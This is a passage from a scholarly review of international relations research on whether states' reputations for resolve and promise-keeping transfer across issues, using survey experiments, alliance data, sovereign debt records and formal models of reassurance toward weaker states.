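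The groups that read about Western countermeasures are more informative about reputation. In 2022, support for force against Taiwan was 0.18 lower among those who read about military measures than among those who read only about the invasion. Schelling would have expected this, since firmness in Europe seems to have discouraged aggression in Asia. But another group in the 2022 experiment read that the West had *not* taken military measures, and its results are in the appendix to *Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War*.

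| What respondents read in June 2022 | Support for force in general, compared with the control group | Support for force against Taiwan, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| The invasion only | +0.17 | +0.20 |
| The invasion and Western economic measures | +0.04 | +0.11 |
| The invasion and Western military measures | −0.06 | +0.02 |
| The invasion and the lack of Western military measures | +0.08 | +0.03 |

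(These estimates come from a sample weighted to resemble China's internet users. Differences from the control group of less than about 0.1 could easily be due to chance.)

Aksoy and colleagues predicted that people who read about Western inaction would be more hawkish than those who read only about the invasion. On Taiwan they were less hawkish, and almost exactly as hawkish as those who read that the West had acted. If respondents had been learning about Taiwan from Western resolve in Ukraine, the inaction and action groups should have given different answers. Aksoy and colleagues suggest that any mention of Western forces may have reminded people what those forces could do, which is close to Press's view that observers judge threats by present power.

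Reading about Western inaction did affect answers to the more general question. Support for the use of force was 0.14 higher among respondents who read about inaction than among those who read about military measures. This resembles Myrick and Wang's result in that news about the Western response affected a general attitude but not attitudes to Taiwan, where the consequences of using force would be enormous. Respondents may have already thought about Taiwan so often that a paragraph about Ukraine did little to change their views.

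The evidence that Western military measures discourage aggression is weaker for 2023. Support for force against Taiwan was 0.11 lower among people who read about these measures than among those who read only about the invasion, but the difference falls just short of statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. In the weighted sample, people who read about the measures were more willing than the control group to use force against Taiwan. Only 1 to 5 percent of respondents had no more than a junior high school education, compared with 56 percent of Chinese internet users, so the weights Aksoy and colleagues applied made a few people represent more than half of the population.

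In 2023, reading about the invasion made strongly nationalist respondents (about three quarters of the sample) more supportive of force, but it seems to have made the least nationalist respondents less supportive.

### Harshness at home

In August 1981, Ronald Reagan fired 11,345 striking air traffic controllers. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus (2022), in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, point out that this had drawbacks at home, because the American public sympathised with the controllers and had to put up with fewer flights. Richard Allen, the national security adviser, called it Reagan's first foreign policy decision. The columnist William Safire predicted that it would give Reagan a reputation for strength and deter the Soviet Union. An aide to Tip O'Neill, the Democratic Speaker of the House, later reported that Soviet officials O'Neill met in Moscow had been impressed.

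Allen worked for Reagan and Safire was making a forecast, so only the aide's report is evidence about Soviet opinion. It describes what officials told American visitors, not what they told one another. Still, O'Neill led the opposing party in the House, so his aide had no obvious reason to flatter the president. The story suggests that a reputation for resolve can carry over from a labour dispute to a nuclear rivalry, but it doesn't show whether the Soviets became more cautious as a result.

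Goldfien and colleagues explain when this should happen with a model descended from the chain-store game. A foreign rival watches a leader make a difficult choice and then decides whether to challenge that leader. How much the rival learns depends on how similar the costs of the choice are to the costs of war, and on salience, meaning how much the leader cares about the matter compared with a foreign crisis. The model represents similarity as the probability that the leader feels both kinds of costs equally keenly. If either similarity or salience is too low, the rival learns nothing.

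Similarity plays the same role as the chance of a shared trait in the earlier example of the strong state and its neighbour. Salience matters because a leader about to lose power at home has little attention left for bluffing foreign audiences, and so behaves more naturally.

Some invented numbers show how these can balance. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 0.5 chance that a leader is resolute. In a foreign crisis, resolute leaders always stand firm, and irresolute ones do so 60 percent of the time to appear resolute. The rival's belief that the leader is resolute rises to 0.63 after a firm stand and falls to zero after a retreat. If the leader instead faces mass protests, resolute leaders always crack down, but irresolute ones do so only 10 percent of the time. If resolve at home and abroad were certain to be the same trait, a crackdown would raise the belief to 0.91. If there is only a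 0.7 chance that they are the same, the rival's belief that the leader is resolute abroad is 0.79 after a crackdown and 0.15 after restraint. That gap of 0.64 is close to the 0.63 gap in the foreign crisis, so the rival learns about as much from the protests.

To test the theory, Goldfien and colleagues asked 1,878 people in June 2021 to judge the leader of an invented country called Arcadia. In the scenario, the United States was considering a naval blockade to stop Arcadia from taking control of an international waterway. Each respondent saw five possible leaders, one at a time, and rated how likely each was to send in the navy. This was a conjoint experiment, which randomizes several features of each profile independently so that researchers can estimate each feature's effect.

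Respondents were 26 percentage points more likely to expect a leader to use force if the leader had fought in an earlier international crisis than if the leader had backed down. Ordering the police to repress protesters violently, rather than standing down, raised that expectation by 24 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from the effect of fighting. Taking power in a coup added 11 points, refusing to compromise over a major domestic policy added 7, and even going ahead with a mildly controversial university speech added about 2.

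Protesters facing armed police are about the weakest opponent a government can have, and the United States is about the strongest. These respondents therefore did carry a large lesson from one context to the other, which was that a leader who would hurt protesters would also fight the United States. Nobody asked them whether such a leader would keep a treaty, but some of their comments went beyond resolve. One respondent wrote that a leader who made good decisions for Arcadia's people would be less likely to send forces against the United States, which sounds more like a judgement of benevolence than of resolve.

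The 24-point difference is between a violent leader and a restrained one. Every profile described one or the other, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from violence making a leader look dangerous and how much from restraint making a leader look safe. Respondents also had only five facts about each leader. An intelligence agency would know hundreds, and might overlook the police response to a protest.

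Goldfien and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with 486 people in January 2022, using a future leader of China and a dispute with the United States in the South China Sea. This time the earlier foreign crisis was a border dispute with India. They told respondents how likely China was to win its disputes, so that people would not confuse resolve with strength. Standing firm against India made respondents expect the leader to stand firm against the United States, so the reputation transferred to a new and stronger opponent. Repressing protesters had a smaller effect, about 80 percent as large on the six-point scale respondents used and two thirds as large when the researchers counted only whether respondents thought force likely.

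This version also included a terrorist attack. The leader could release prisoners as the terrorists demanded, order a lawful police campaign, or have the police burn down a village they believed was sheltering terrorists. Lawful force made the leader look more resolute than giving in did, and burning the village had an even larger effect. To explain the larger effect, Goldfien and colleagues suggest that indiscriminate violence has consequences more like those of war, and that people may take a lack of ethics as a sign that a leader will use force. They acknowledge that this could give leaders an incentive to abuse people at home.

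Officials sometimes reason in the same way. Jerrold Post, who had profiled foreign leaders for the CIA, told Congress in 1990 that Saddam Hussein's swift execution of a fellow plotter after his coup was typical of how he treated commitments. Post predicted that Saddam would eliminate any person or country he saw as a threat, however loyal they had been. Post was judging Saddam's trustworthiness toward other states from how he had treated one defenceless man.

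In 2017 the American national security adviser, H. R. McMaster, cited North Korea's brutality toward its own people as evidence that nobody could deter its leader, Kim Jong Un. But he was speaking publicly during a confrontation, when calling an adversary a monster is useful whether or not one believes it. A more convincing example is what the American embassy in Moscow reported after Khrushchev began to dismantle Stalin's system at home. It said that Soviet leaders still meant to compete, but under more sensible rules and with a clear understanding that modern war would ruin them. Goldfien and colleagues take this as a case in which milder conduct at home lowered estimates of resolve, but that conduct might equally have made the Soviet leaders look safer to deal with.

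### Leaders, circumstances and feelings

The Arcadia experiment concerns a leader's record, so it can't separate the leader's reputation from the country's. A researcher can separate them by keeping the record the same and varying whether the leader responsible for it is still in power. Experiments by Renshon, Dafoe and Huth suggest that reputations attach to both leaders and states. Goldfien and colleagues chose autocracies for their scenarios, partly because autocrats have more control over foreign policy. That choice probably made the leader's domestic record seem more relevant than it would in most democracies.

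Joshua Kertzer, Jonathan Renshon and Keren Yarhi-Milo used a conjoint experiment to study how people weigh a state's past conduct against other information. They described ordinary citizens as "intuitive deterrence theorists", because respondents paid attention to a state's military capabilities, what it had at stake and how it had acted before. This finding contradicts any claim that people ignore the past when they know about present power and interests. It is weaker evidence against Press's historical argument, which is about senior officials in a crisis.

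It is also risky to conclude from such experiments that the past matters more or less than power does, because each effect depends on the contrast the researchers choose. A leader who shot protesters differs greatly from one who told the police to stand down, and a milder contrast would have produced a smaller effect. The effect of capabilities would grow if the profiles ranged from a tiny army to a superpower's.

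Chubb (2026), in *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?*, studied how 13,051 people in eleven countries judged China's resolve in a crisis. People with negative feelings toward China tended to think it more resolute. Chubb warns that a government trying to look determined will be most convincing to the people who already dislike it, and that this may harden their opposition to compromise.

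The pattern fits Mercer's theory, in which adversaries readily attribute firmness to character. But respondents' feelings were not randomly assigned, so the causation could run the other way. A Filipino or Vietnamese respondent who thinks China is determined to get its way at sea has good reason to dislike it. (Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* describes a similar 2022 survey of eleven places, including the Philippines and Vietnam.) If dislike does influence judgements of resolve, a state's conduct toward the weak can indirectly affect its reputation. Observers disgusted by how it treats its neighbour may come to view everything else it does more negatively.

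### Breaking a commitment to peace

Most of these experiments are about resolve. Makito Takei studied something closer to trustworthiness, giving 1,515 American adults a hypothetical scenario about military buildups by China and Japan. Takei tested the theory that a state can reassure others by publicly committing itself to peace, because breaking the commitment would damage its reputation. This strategy, which scholars call tying one's hands, works only if the damage would be real and substantial.

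Takei found that breaking the commitment damaged the state's reputation, but respondents still wanted to cooperate with it on other issues. This looks like a partial reputation, in which people stop believing a state's promises about its army but keep trading with it. Kehoe and Cole's model of government debt instead requires a general reputation.

However, respondents may have wanted to cooperate with the state without trusting it. They may have expected it to cheat again but still thought a climate or trade agreement was worth having, perhaps with stricter inspections. In that case, the bad reputation transferred fully, and respondents accepted the risk. Brad LeVeck and Neil Narang have examined similar questions about states that violate their alliances. Cheating is harder to accept in an alliance because a state may need its ally's help to survive.

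### From respondents to governments

Respondents in these experiments are mostly ordinary people who answer questions online in a few minutes. Researchers use them partly because presidents and generals are hard to recruit. Some researchers get closer to such leaders by surveying people who work on foreign policy but don't make it. In *Can Rising Powers Reassure?*, Powers and Strange (2023) gave their scenarios to both the public and staff at American think tanks. Other researchers have used the method to study whether powerful states can make believable promises of restraint.

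Some evidence suggests that elites and the public respond alike. Goldfien and colleagues cite a 2022 review in which Kertzer compared 162 effects from 48 paired experiments on elites and ordinary people. In 88 percent of the comparisons, the effects were statistically indistinguishable in direction and size between the two groups. The most troublesome exceptions were experiments in which elites and the public had to judge each other's beliefs or behaviour.

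This is reassuring about how people reason from a given set of facts. But "indistinguishable" is weaker than "identical", because small samples of officials can hide sizeable differences. More importantly, officials who fill in a questionnaire don't risk losing a war. In a real crisis they argue with colleagues, read intelligence reports and know that the other side may be trying to mislead them. The experiments establish that people from many walks of life will use a state's record when they are given it, but they can't show how often a cabinet thinks to look at it.

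Public opinion can also matter in its own right because it constrains what governments can do. Aksoy and colleagues argue that this is true even in China, where international disputes are closely connected to nationalism and the Communist Party's legitimacy. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022 despite Beijing's warnings, many Chinese people were angry that their army did so little, which put pressure on the leadership. On this view, the experiments directly measure a constraint on governments. But an increase of eight percentage points in support for force, measured minutes after people read a news item, may not last long enough to constrain a government.

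In their work on polarization, Myrick and Wang took the unusual step of checking a survey result against what governments did. They examined how eight rivals of the United States, including China, Russia and Iran, behaved before and after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. If signs of American weakness embolden rivals, the attack should have been a good opportunity for them to act. The rivals became slightly more hostile toward the United States than toward other countries, but the increase lasted no more than two weeks and consisted mainly of minor acts such as statements mocking American democracy.

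## Kept and broken promises: alliances, debts and treaties

Governments' choices of allies and banks' choices of borrowers are better evidence of whom they trust than survey answers are. A government that relies on a treacherous ally can lose a war, and a bank that lends to a dishonest government can lose its money, while people who answer a survey lose nothing if they trust the wrong country. Treaties and loan contracts also set out in advance what a government owes, so it is easier to tell whether it kept its word than whether it looked resolute in a crisis. Researchers can check whether other states and lenders treated it differently afterwards.

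### Whether unreliable states find allies

States that keep their alliance commitments find new allies more easily than states that break them. Gibler (2008), in *The Costs of Reneging*, studied alliances instead of crises because governments choose which crises to enter, which had distorted earlier tests. He looked at pairs of states and found that violating an earlier alliance made a new one less likely, and that a state's alliance record also affected its disputes. Crescenzi, Kathman and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation*, reached a similar conclusion about alliances using data from 1816 to 2000 and a measure that gives older violations less weight.

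Both findings suggest that governments learn from promises made to others. But some of the effect could come from abandoned allies refusing to sign again, which involves no transfer. A state that has just deserted an ally may also want fewer alliances, whatever other states think of it. Kimball and Alatassi (2009), in *Previous commitments & future promises*, objected that Gibler had not considered how power and democracy might alter the effect. They studied 60 states whose alliances had ended before 1950 and found that other states forgave violators under some conditions.

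The information in a violation also depends on what other states were doing at the time. LeVeck and Narang (2017), in *How International Reputation Matters*, argue that a broken alliance is a useful signal only if it separates reliable states from unreliable ones, so it counts for less when many states are defaulting at once. Bayes' rule gives the same result. Suppose an observer thinks a state has a 50 percent chance of being reliable, and that in normal times reliable states break 5 percent of their alliances and unreliable ones break 40 percent. A violation lowers the observer's estimate to 11 percent. If a general upheaval raises the two rates to 50 and 70 percent, a violation lowers the estimate only to 42 percent.

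Unreliable states do still find allies, though, and Narang and LeVeck (2019), in *International reputation and alliance portfolios*, set out to explain why. They compare a government's alliances to an investor's portfolio, in which a risky asset does less harm if the investor holds several others. If a state's only ally has a 40 percent chance of deserting it, the state will fight alone 40 percent of the time. With three such allies, each deciding independently, the chance that all of them desert is 6.4 percent. (These numbers are invented, and the protection largely disappears if a single crisis would make all three desert together.)

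In data for 1919 to 2001, unreliable states were more likely to be in multilateral alliances, where other members dilute the risk, than in bilateral ones. States that did sign bilateral alliances with unreliable partners signed more bilateral alliances. Bilateral alliances made up 87 percent of all alliances but on average only about a quarter of each state's alliances, because a few states held so many. The Soviet Union, for example, had twelve in 1967.

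A bad reputation can therefore change the kind of alliance a state gets without preventing it from getting one. Narang and LeVeck's leading example is less convincing than their statistics. They point out that NATO admitted Western European states before Eastern European ones, which its members feared would be unreliable. But the members doubted what the newcomers could and would do, and the example includes no record of broken alliances that might have caused those doubts.

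Partners can also ask for stricter terms. *Reputation, Symmetry, and Alliance Design* (Mattes 2012) examined bilateral alliances from the same period. Mattes expected alliances with states that had a history of violations to include more precise obligations, links to other issues and more joint military institutions, but mainly when the partners had similar power. A major power allied with a minor one may not need such safeguards, while the minor power needs them but lacks the bargaining strength to get them. The results generally supported her expectations.

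A great power that has broken its word can apparently go on signing treaties with weak states on much the same terms as before, because they cannot demand better. Only its equals can penalise it for its record. Mattes finds that equals do respond to past violations, but it is unclear from those findings whether they care when the victim was weak. Sorting the violations by the strength of the abandoned ally would help answer that.

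In a survey of South Koreans from a dissertation by Leppo, respondents trusted an agreement with an unreliable partner less and wanted less military integration with that partner. This suggests a different response to unreliability from that of the governments Mattes studied, which tried to bind unreliable allies through joint institutions. Both responses are sensible, because joint institutions make desertion harder but also more damaging if it happens.

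### The alliances before 1914

Gregory Miller's book *The Shadow of the Past* (2012) covers the great powers from Britain's decision to end its "splendid isolation" around 1900 through the three crises that Mercer studied. Miller concludes that states with a reputation for reliability found reliable allies more easily and had more freedom within their alliances. He also finds that states tended to keep their allies even when their own reputations declined.

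Miller and Mercer disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Mercer asked whether governments expected an ally that had backed down to do so again, while Miller asked whom they were willing to form alliances with. A government may decide that its ally is unreliable but keep it for lack of a better one. France, for instance, had few ways to threaten Germany from the east without Russia. The effect of reputation is hard to isolate when there are only a handful of great powers, each with geographical reasons for its choices.

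Italy's conduct in the First World War is hard to reconcile with the view that disloyalty repels new partners. Italy had been allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary since 1882, but it stayed neutral when they went to war in 1914 and attacked Austria-Hungary in 1915. Britain, France and Russia did not hold this against Italy. They had promised it territory in a secret treaty to get it to change sides.

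### When allies want disloyalty

In *What Allies Want*, Henry (2020) argues that allies look for reliability in a powerful protector, rather than loyalty as a character trait. Henry considers a protector reliable if it poses little risk of abandoning its allies or dragging them into a war they don't want. Loyalty to one ally can increase the risk of unwanted war for the others.

His main case is the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55. Communist China attacked Quemoy, an offshore island held by the government on Taiwan, an American partner. American leaders hesitated to force Taiwan to give up disputed islands because they feared looking disloyal. But other American allies in Asia and Europe, notably Britain, urged them to do so because they feared a war with China more than they minded abandoning some islands. In April 1955 President Eisenhower encouraged Taiwan to withdraw and offered in exchange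 to station a division of marines on its main island. So the firmness over Taiwan that Khrushchev saw as evidence of Eisenhower's resolve could look reckless to an ally.

Henry (2022), in *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence*, extends the argument to American alliances with South Korea, Japan, the Philippines, Australia and New Zealand. Allies watched how the United States treated the others, so its reputation carried over to some extent. But each ally judged that treatment by its own interests, and one that feared escalation more than abandonment might praise American disloyalty to another ally.

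In *Article Review 1063* (2021), Luis Simón finds the central point convincing but doubts how widely the Taiwan case applies. The United States signed a defence treaty with Taiwan only in December 1954, after the crisis had begun, and deliberately left unclear whether it covered the offshore islands. Pressing Taiwan to withdraw from the islands therefore did not clearly break a promise. Simón adds that the theory covers crises but not peacetime, when allies form much of their opinion of a protector. An ally may also tolerate American unreliability in a distant region if that frees American forces to defend the ally.

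The Taiwan case is good evidence of what allies wanted but weaker evidence of what they would have concluded from a clear betrayal, because a government can welcome a disloyal act and still remember that its protector is capable of one. Still, Henry's argument makes it risky to assume that a strong state would be alarmed whenever another strong state abandons a weak one.

### Fighting to impress a future ally

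A state that wants an alliance has to show that it will be useful, but it may have no record with its potential ally. *Fighting to Be Friends* (Yoder and Cohen, 2025) models how it can show its usefulness through its treatment of other states. In the model, a patron is deciding whether to ally with a weaker state that is bargaining with the patron's rival. The patron doesn't know whether the weaker state would later help against that rival or take the benefits of the alliance and do nothing.

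Suppose, with invented numbers, that an alliance would require a patron to give a weaker state 15 in arms, money and obligations, and that a loyal ally's help is worth 30 to the patron. The patron should sign only if it sees more than a 50 percent chance that the ally is loyal. A disloyal ally would gain the 15 and contribute nothing. A loyal one would gain the 15, plus perhaps another 15 from the better settlement the two could win from the rival together, minus 6 for mobilising its forces, or 24 in all. If rejecting the rival's offer and fighting leaves the weaker state 20 worse off, the fight is worthwhile only for a loyal ally, so the patron can trust a state that fights.

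A would-be ally's need to convince a patron can cause a war with a rival, even when the two states know everything about each other's strength and resolve. If the alliance is valuable enough, no offer from the rival will satisfy the would-be ally.

Yoder and Cohen's main example is China's entry into the Korean War. Stalin doubted that Mao was a true revolutionary and suspected he would not want to quarrel with the Americans. Mao had twice refused North Korean requests for help, and in October 1949 Chinese leaders still agreed that the North should not attack. In January 1950 Stalin agreed to discuss an alliance. Mao then sent 50,000 to 70,000 troops to North Korea, and Stalin left him the final decision on whether to go ahead with the invasion. When Stalin asked for five or six divisions in October 1950, Mao sent nine, although he knew they would at first lack Soviet air cover. Soviet aid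 to China rose sharply, and Mao later recalled that Stalin had not fully trusted him until China intervened.

American troops were also approaching China's border, which gave it a more obvious reason to fight. Yoder and Cohen accept this and don't claim that China would otherwise have stayed out. Their best evidence is timing, since the January deployment came nine months before American forces entered North Korea. China also refused all proposals for direct talks for eight months after it entered the war, which makes little sense if it only wanted the Americans off its border. But the Soviet Union and China had signed their treaty in February 1950, months before China intervened, so the fighting can explain a closer alliance but not the decision to sign the treaty.

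Stalin also based his inference on behavior much like the behavior he was trying to predict. He wanted to know whether Mao would stand up to the United States, and he watched him do it. Mao showed that he shared Stalin's enemies, which is different from showing that he was honest.

In one version of the model, the would-be ally bargains with a state that the patron already protects. Concessions then reassure the patron, because a quarrel would weaken the patron's side and a loyal ally would mind that more than a disloyal one. After the Second World War, the United States wanted a revived Japan as a barrier to communism, while Australia still feared Japan. Washington made an alliance conditional on Australia's accepting a generous peace with Japan, and Australia got one in 1951. Bismarck had set a similar condition when Italy sought an alliance with Germany, remarking that "the key to the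 German door was to be found in Vienna".

A strong state may judge another state by how it treats a third country, if the strong state cares about that country. Kindness to a country that the strong state protects is evidence that the two states have compatible goals. Kindness to a country that the strong state dislikes could count against the other state, and kindness to a country that nobody values may go unnoticed.

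### What lenders learn from a default

Lenders judge governments by their records. In *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), the political scientist Michael Tomz examined sovereign lending over three centuries. His theory has three types of borrower: stalwarts, who repay in good times and bad; fair-weather borrowers, who repay only in good times; and lemons, who may default even in good times. Lenders can't see a government's type, so they should charge a newcomer more until it has built up a record.

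Tomz found that new borrowers paid higher interest than established ones with good records, and that the difference shrank as the new borrowers kept repaying. Lenders also inferred less from a default in a depression than from one in a boom, while a government that kept paying through the depression of the 1930s showed that it was more reliable than a borrower that repaid only in good times. Tomz also examined other explanations for repayment and found little evidence that creditors regularly used gunboats or trade sanctions to punish default.

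The American states that defaulted in the 1840s are a useful test of reputation because creditors had few other ways to make them repay. Foreign lenders could not sue them in federal courts, and nobody could easily impose a trade embargo on Pennsylvania alone. States nevertheless agreed to repay, and the economist William English explains this largely by their concern for their reputations. His explanation fits badly with Bulow and Rogoff's proof that the threat of losing future loans can't support lending, and suggests that governments can't replace a loan with savings as easily as the proof assumes.

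In all this evidence, a lender learns from how a government treated other lenders, so the reputation reaches new partners but stays within the issue of debt. *Models of Sovereign Debt* (Cole and Kehoe 1998) proposes a general reputation, under which exporters and foreign investors should draw the same lesson as bankers. Researchers can look for this in trade and investment after a default, but other causes could produce the same pattern.

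| What might reduce trade and investment after a default | Business with the unpaid creditors' countries | Business with other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation by creditors | Falls | Little change |
| A general reputation for cheating | Falls | Falls |
| The economic crisis that led to the default | Falls | Falls |

In 2005 the economist Andrew Rose found that after a government renegotiated its debts, its trade with its creditors fell by about 8 percent a year for roughly fifteen years, which suggested that creditors were retaliating. José Vicente Martinez and Guido Sandleris later compared trade with creditors to trade with other countries and found that the fall after defaults was not concentrated among creditors, which counts against retaliation. Damage to a country's general reputation could explain this pattern, but so could the crisis itself, because a country in crisis buys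 less from everyone and struggles to finance its exports.

The evidence from foreign investment is clearer, and it counts against the idea that a government has a single general reputation. Rodrigo Fuentes and Diego Saravia found that investment fell after a default, but the fall came from the countries whose creditors had suffered. If investors elsewhere had also concluded that the government was untrustworthy, they should have invested less too.

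They may have been right not to. Tomz and Mark Wright compared defaults with expropriations, in which a government seizes foreign-owned businesses, and found that the two tended to happen in different periods. Expropriations were common in the 1970s, when few governments defaulted, and had become rare by the 1980s, when many did. A government's willingness to default was apparently a poor guide to whether it would expropriate.

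### One reputation or several

No world police force makes states comply with treaties. International lawyers have traditionally explained compliance by saying that a state that breaks one treaty loses credibility in all of them. In *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, Downs and Jones (2002) argue that this exaggerates the damage. They note that a state often keeps some agreements much better than others, and that its partners would be foolish to ignore the difference.

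They compare a state to a teenager who has promised to build a website but cannot. A neighbour who barely knows him might conclude that he is untrustworthy and cancel plans for him to look after the house. A neighbour who has employed him happily for years will conclude only that he knows less about programming than he thinks. Similarly, a new state may have a single reputation, while an established one has several.

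On this account, a broken treaty should lower expectations about another agreement only if the costs of complying with the two rise and fall for similar reasons and the state values the other agreement no more than the one it broke. In an invented example of why value matters, a strong state gains 5 a year from a fishing treaty with a weak neighbour and 50 from a trade treaty with another strong state. If a recession makes each treaty cost 10 more a year to keep, the first state will break the fishing treaty and keep the trade treaty. The other strong state has no reason to worry, because it could have predicted both decisions. But if the first state broke the trade treaty, the neighbour should expect it to break the fishing treaty as well.

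Downs and Jones conclude that reputation protects powerful states most, since they tend to be at the centre of the relationships that other states value. Weak states therefore learn more readily from how a state treats strong ones than strong states learn from how it treats weak ones. Their finding is probably the best argument against expecting a strong state to worry about how another state treats weak ones.

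But this argument assumes that every government keeps its promises only when doing so pays. If some governments would honour the fishing treaty even at a loss, breaking it shows that this government is not one of them. The other strong state then learns that the government will keep the trade treaty only while that pays. It can ignore this if the cost of keeping the trade treaty will never exceed 50, but not if it fears a crisis could push the cost higher.

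In *How International Law Works* (2008), the legal scholar Andrew Guzman accepts that a state can have different reputations in different areas of law, but thinks that its conduct in one area still influences expectations in others. The effect depends largely on why the state broke its promise. A violation caused by general contempt for legal obligations would affect expectations in every area, while one caused by pressure from farmers would mostly affect them in agricultural trade.

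Brewster, in a review of Guzman's book, points out that reputation will do much less to promote compliance if past acts reveal little about future ones, as could happen after a change of government. She also approves of his distinction between a reputation for complying with the law and one for being a good global citizen. A state that refuses to join the International Criminal Court breaks no promise, but many people may think worse of it. The two reputations can conflict, as when a government could stop a genocide only by using force illegally.

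A strong state could exploit a neighbour to which it has promised nothing and still keep a perfect record of compliance. An observer who consulted only that record would think the state more trustworthy than it is.

Brewster (2013) gives reasons to doubt the conventional wisdom that courts and tribunals make reputations spread further by announcing who broke the rules. A formal remedy can make a breach seem acceptable. If a trade agreement lets the injured country impose a set amount of retaliatory tariffs, a government that breaks a rule and accepts the tariffs can say that it has done what the agreement requires, and others may think no worse of it.

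American trade policy offers a current test of whether a broken economic promise makes allies doubt a military one. In 2025 the United States imposed new tariffs on many of its allies, including South Korea, with which it had a free trade agreement. Ko (2026), in *Alliance Dilemmas Under the Trump Administration*, treats predictability and trust as central to the stability of American alliances and discusses South Korea's fears of both abandonment and entrapment. But a fall in South Korean trust after the tariffs could instead reflect Donald Trump's long-standing complaints about the cost of keeping American troops there. To isolate the effect of the tariffs, a researcher could remind some South Korean respondents of them, chosen at random, and then ask all respondents whether the United States would defend South Korea.

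### Whether trustworthiness travels further than resolve

A reputation for keeping promises carries over to new partners at least as reliably as a reputation for resolve carries over to new opponents. The evidence on promises comes from both alliances and lending, where governments and investors have a great deal to lose. The evidence on resolve depends more heavily on a single study, by Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo. The sizes of the effects are hard to compare because failing to gain an alliance and facing another dispute are such different outcomes.

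Neither a reputation for resolve nor one for honesty seems to carry over easily from one issue to another, judging by Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's results on territory, Takei's experiment and the research on investment after defaults. Governments seem to keep their word selectively, and their partners have noticed. This is more surprising for honesty than for resolve, since a government can care about one island and not another, but its word should be equally good on any issue.

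## Whether conduct toward the weak informs the strong: theory and experiments

If governments keep their word selectively, a strong state has some reason to ignore how another strong state treats weak ones. But it also has a reason to pay attention, because a weak state can't force others to treat it well. A strong state that treats it well anyway may be doing so because it wants to rather than out of fear.

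### Behaviour that nobody can enforce

The political scientist Andrew Kydd made an early version of this argument in *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997), an article about security seekers, which are states that want to be safe and don't want to dominate anyone. Two of them could still fight if each mistook the other for an aggressor. Kydd argued that they don't, because a state's policies, including those toward ethnic minorities and weaker neighbours, help to reveal its motives. A government that enjoys dominating others can usually start with people who can't resist.

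Good behaviour toward an equal is harder to interpret than good behaviour toward the weak. In the earlier invented example, an observer starts with a belief of 0.5 that a government is good. Seeing the government cooperate with an equal should raise that belief only to 0.53, whereas seeing it treat a weak neighbour kindly should raise it to 0.75.

Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, applies similar reasoning to states whose power is growing. A rising state has to behave well while stronger states can still punish it. It may stop when they no longer can, so its good behaviour now is a poor guide to how it will behave later. A hostile rising state also has a reason to hide its aims, because stronger states may try to hold it back if it reveals them early, and it can pursue them on better terms later. Yoder thinks outsiders know more about a declining power, because it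 probably revealed its preferences when it was strongest and least constrained.

His main example is China in the early 2000s. China had not yet tried to change the international order significantly, but some American observers pointed out that even a hostile China would have cooperated at that stage, to keep its economy growing and avoid provoking the United States. By this logic, the observers would have learned more from how China treated countries that were already much weaker than it was.

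This evidence becomes less informative once the strong state knows that others are using it. Suppose a bad government realises that a powerful observer is judging it by its treatment of its neighbour, and starts being kind 80 percent of the time instead of 30. Kindness now raises the observer's belief that the government is good only from 0.5 to 0.53, no more than seeing it cooperate with an equal would. Harshness would still lower that belief to about 0.33. The neighbour is much better off, since its overall chance of kind treatment rises from 60 to 85 percent. A concern for reputation can therefore protect the weak even when the strong learn very little from seeing them treated kindly.

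The best evidence should then come from what a government did when it expected its conduct to stay hidden or thought no powerful state cared. But powerful states are less likely to collect information about places they don't care about, which makes this evidence harder for them to get.

### Leaving a region to see what happens

A declining state can try to make a rising state's behaviour more revealing by withdrawing from a region, a strategy called retrenchment that Yoder has studied formally. While the declining state's forces are there, a hostile rising state can gain little by bullying nearby countries, so it waits. Once those forces leave, it can gain a lot at once, so it has less reason to wait.

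The test might work as follows, again with invented numbers. While the troops remain, a benign rising state treats the region's small countries well 98 percent of the time, and a hostile one does so 95 percent of the time. Good conduct then raises the declining state's belief that the rising state is benign only from 0.5 to 0.51, too little to be useful. After the troops leave, the benign state treats the small countries well 95 percent of the time and the hostile one 40 percent. Good conduct now raises the belief from 0.5 to 0.70, and bad conduct lowers it to 0.08.

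The withdrawal has to be tempting enough to make a hostile state reveal itself, but the region can't be so valuable that losing it would cripple the state running the test. A patient hostile state may also recognize the test and keep behaving well. The small countries bear much of the harm, since they lose their protection so that a distant power can learn from what happens to them.

Yoder mentions a second method, in which the declining state imposes limited containment whatever the rising state does. A hostile rising state then gains less by hiding its aims, because it will meet some opposition anyway.

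### What kindness costs an honest state

A signal works best if sending it hurts dishonest states much more than honest ones. Threats often work this way. A leader who publicly promises to fight and then backs down will look weak or incompetent, but a leader who intends to fight doesn't face this problem. Yoder argues that states trying to show goodwill have fewer signals of this kind. A country that cuts its army to reassure one rival becomes more vulnerable to that rival and to everyone else, so even a peaceful government may refuse, and observers can't conclude much from its refusal.

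Treating weak countries well is cheaper than disarming, since a state that respects its neighbour's fishing grounds doesn't make itself vulnerable to another great power. Domestic policy has a similar advantage. McManus and her coauthors, in *The Domestic Sources of International Trust*, argue that domestic choices are often more useful than arms reductions for building trust between rivals, because they reveal something about a state's intentions without giving an untrustworthy rival an opening. How a government treats a minority at home fits this description well. (Observers may still care more about who the victims are than about how badly they suffer. American officials warmed to the Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser in 1958 after he cracked down on Egyptian communists.)

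Yoder points out, however, that a state that passes up an easy expansion against a weak neighbour may give up power it could use to defend itself. If a small neighbour controls a strait that an enemy fleet could use, a government might seize the strait out of fear, even if it had no general wish to exploit anyone. Fear would not excuse looting a neighbour that had nothing to do with its security. A strong observer should therefore learn more from cruelty that brings no military advantage.

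A weak country can also make a rising state more believable, simply by wanting something different from what a strong country wants. *Power Shifts, Multiple Audiences and Credible Reassurance* (2020) presents a model in which a rising state makes public statements to two audiences. If the audiences' preferences are far enough apart, the state can't please both, so even words alone carry information. Its statements are more believable when they match what the weaker audience wants, presumably because the state then risks offending the audience that could hurt it more.

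### Which issue an act was about

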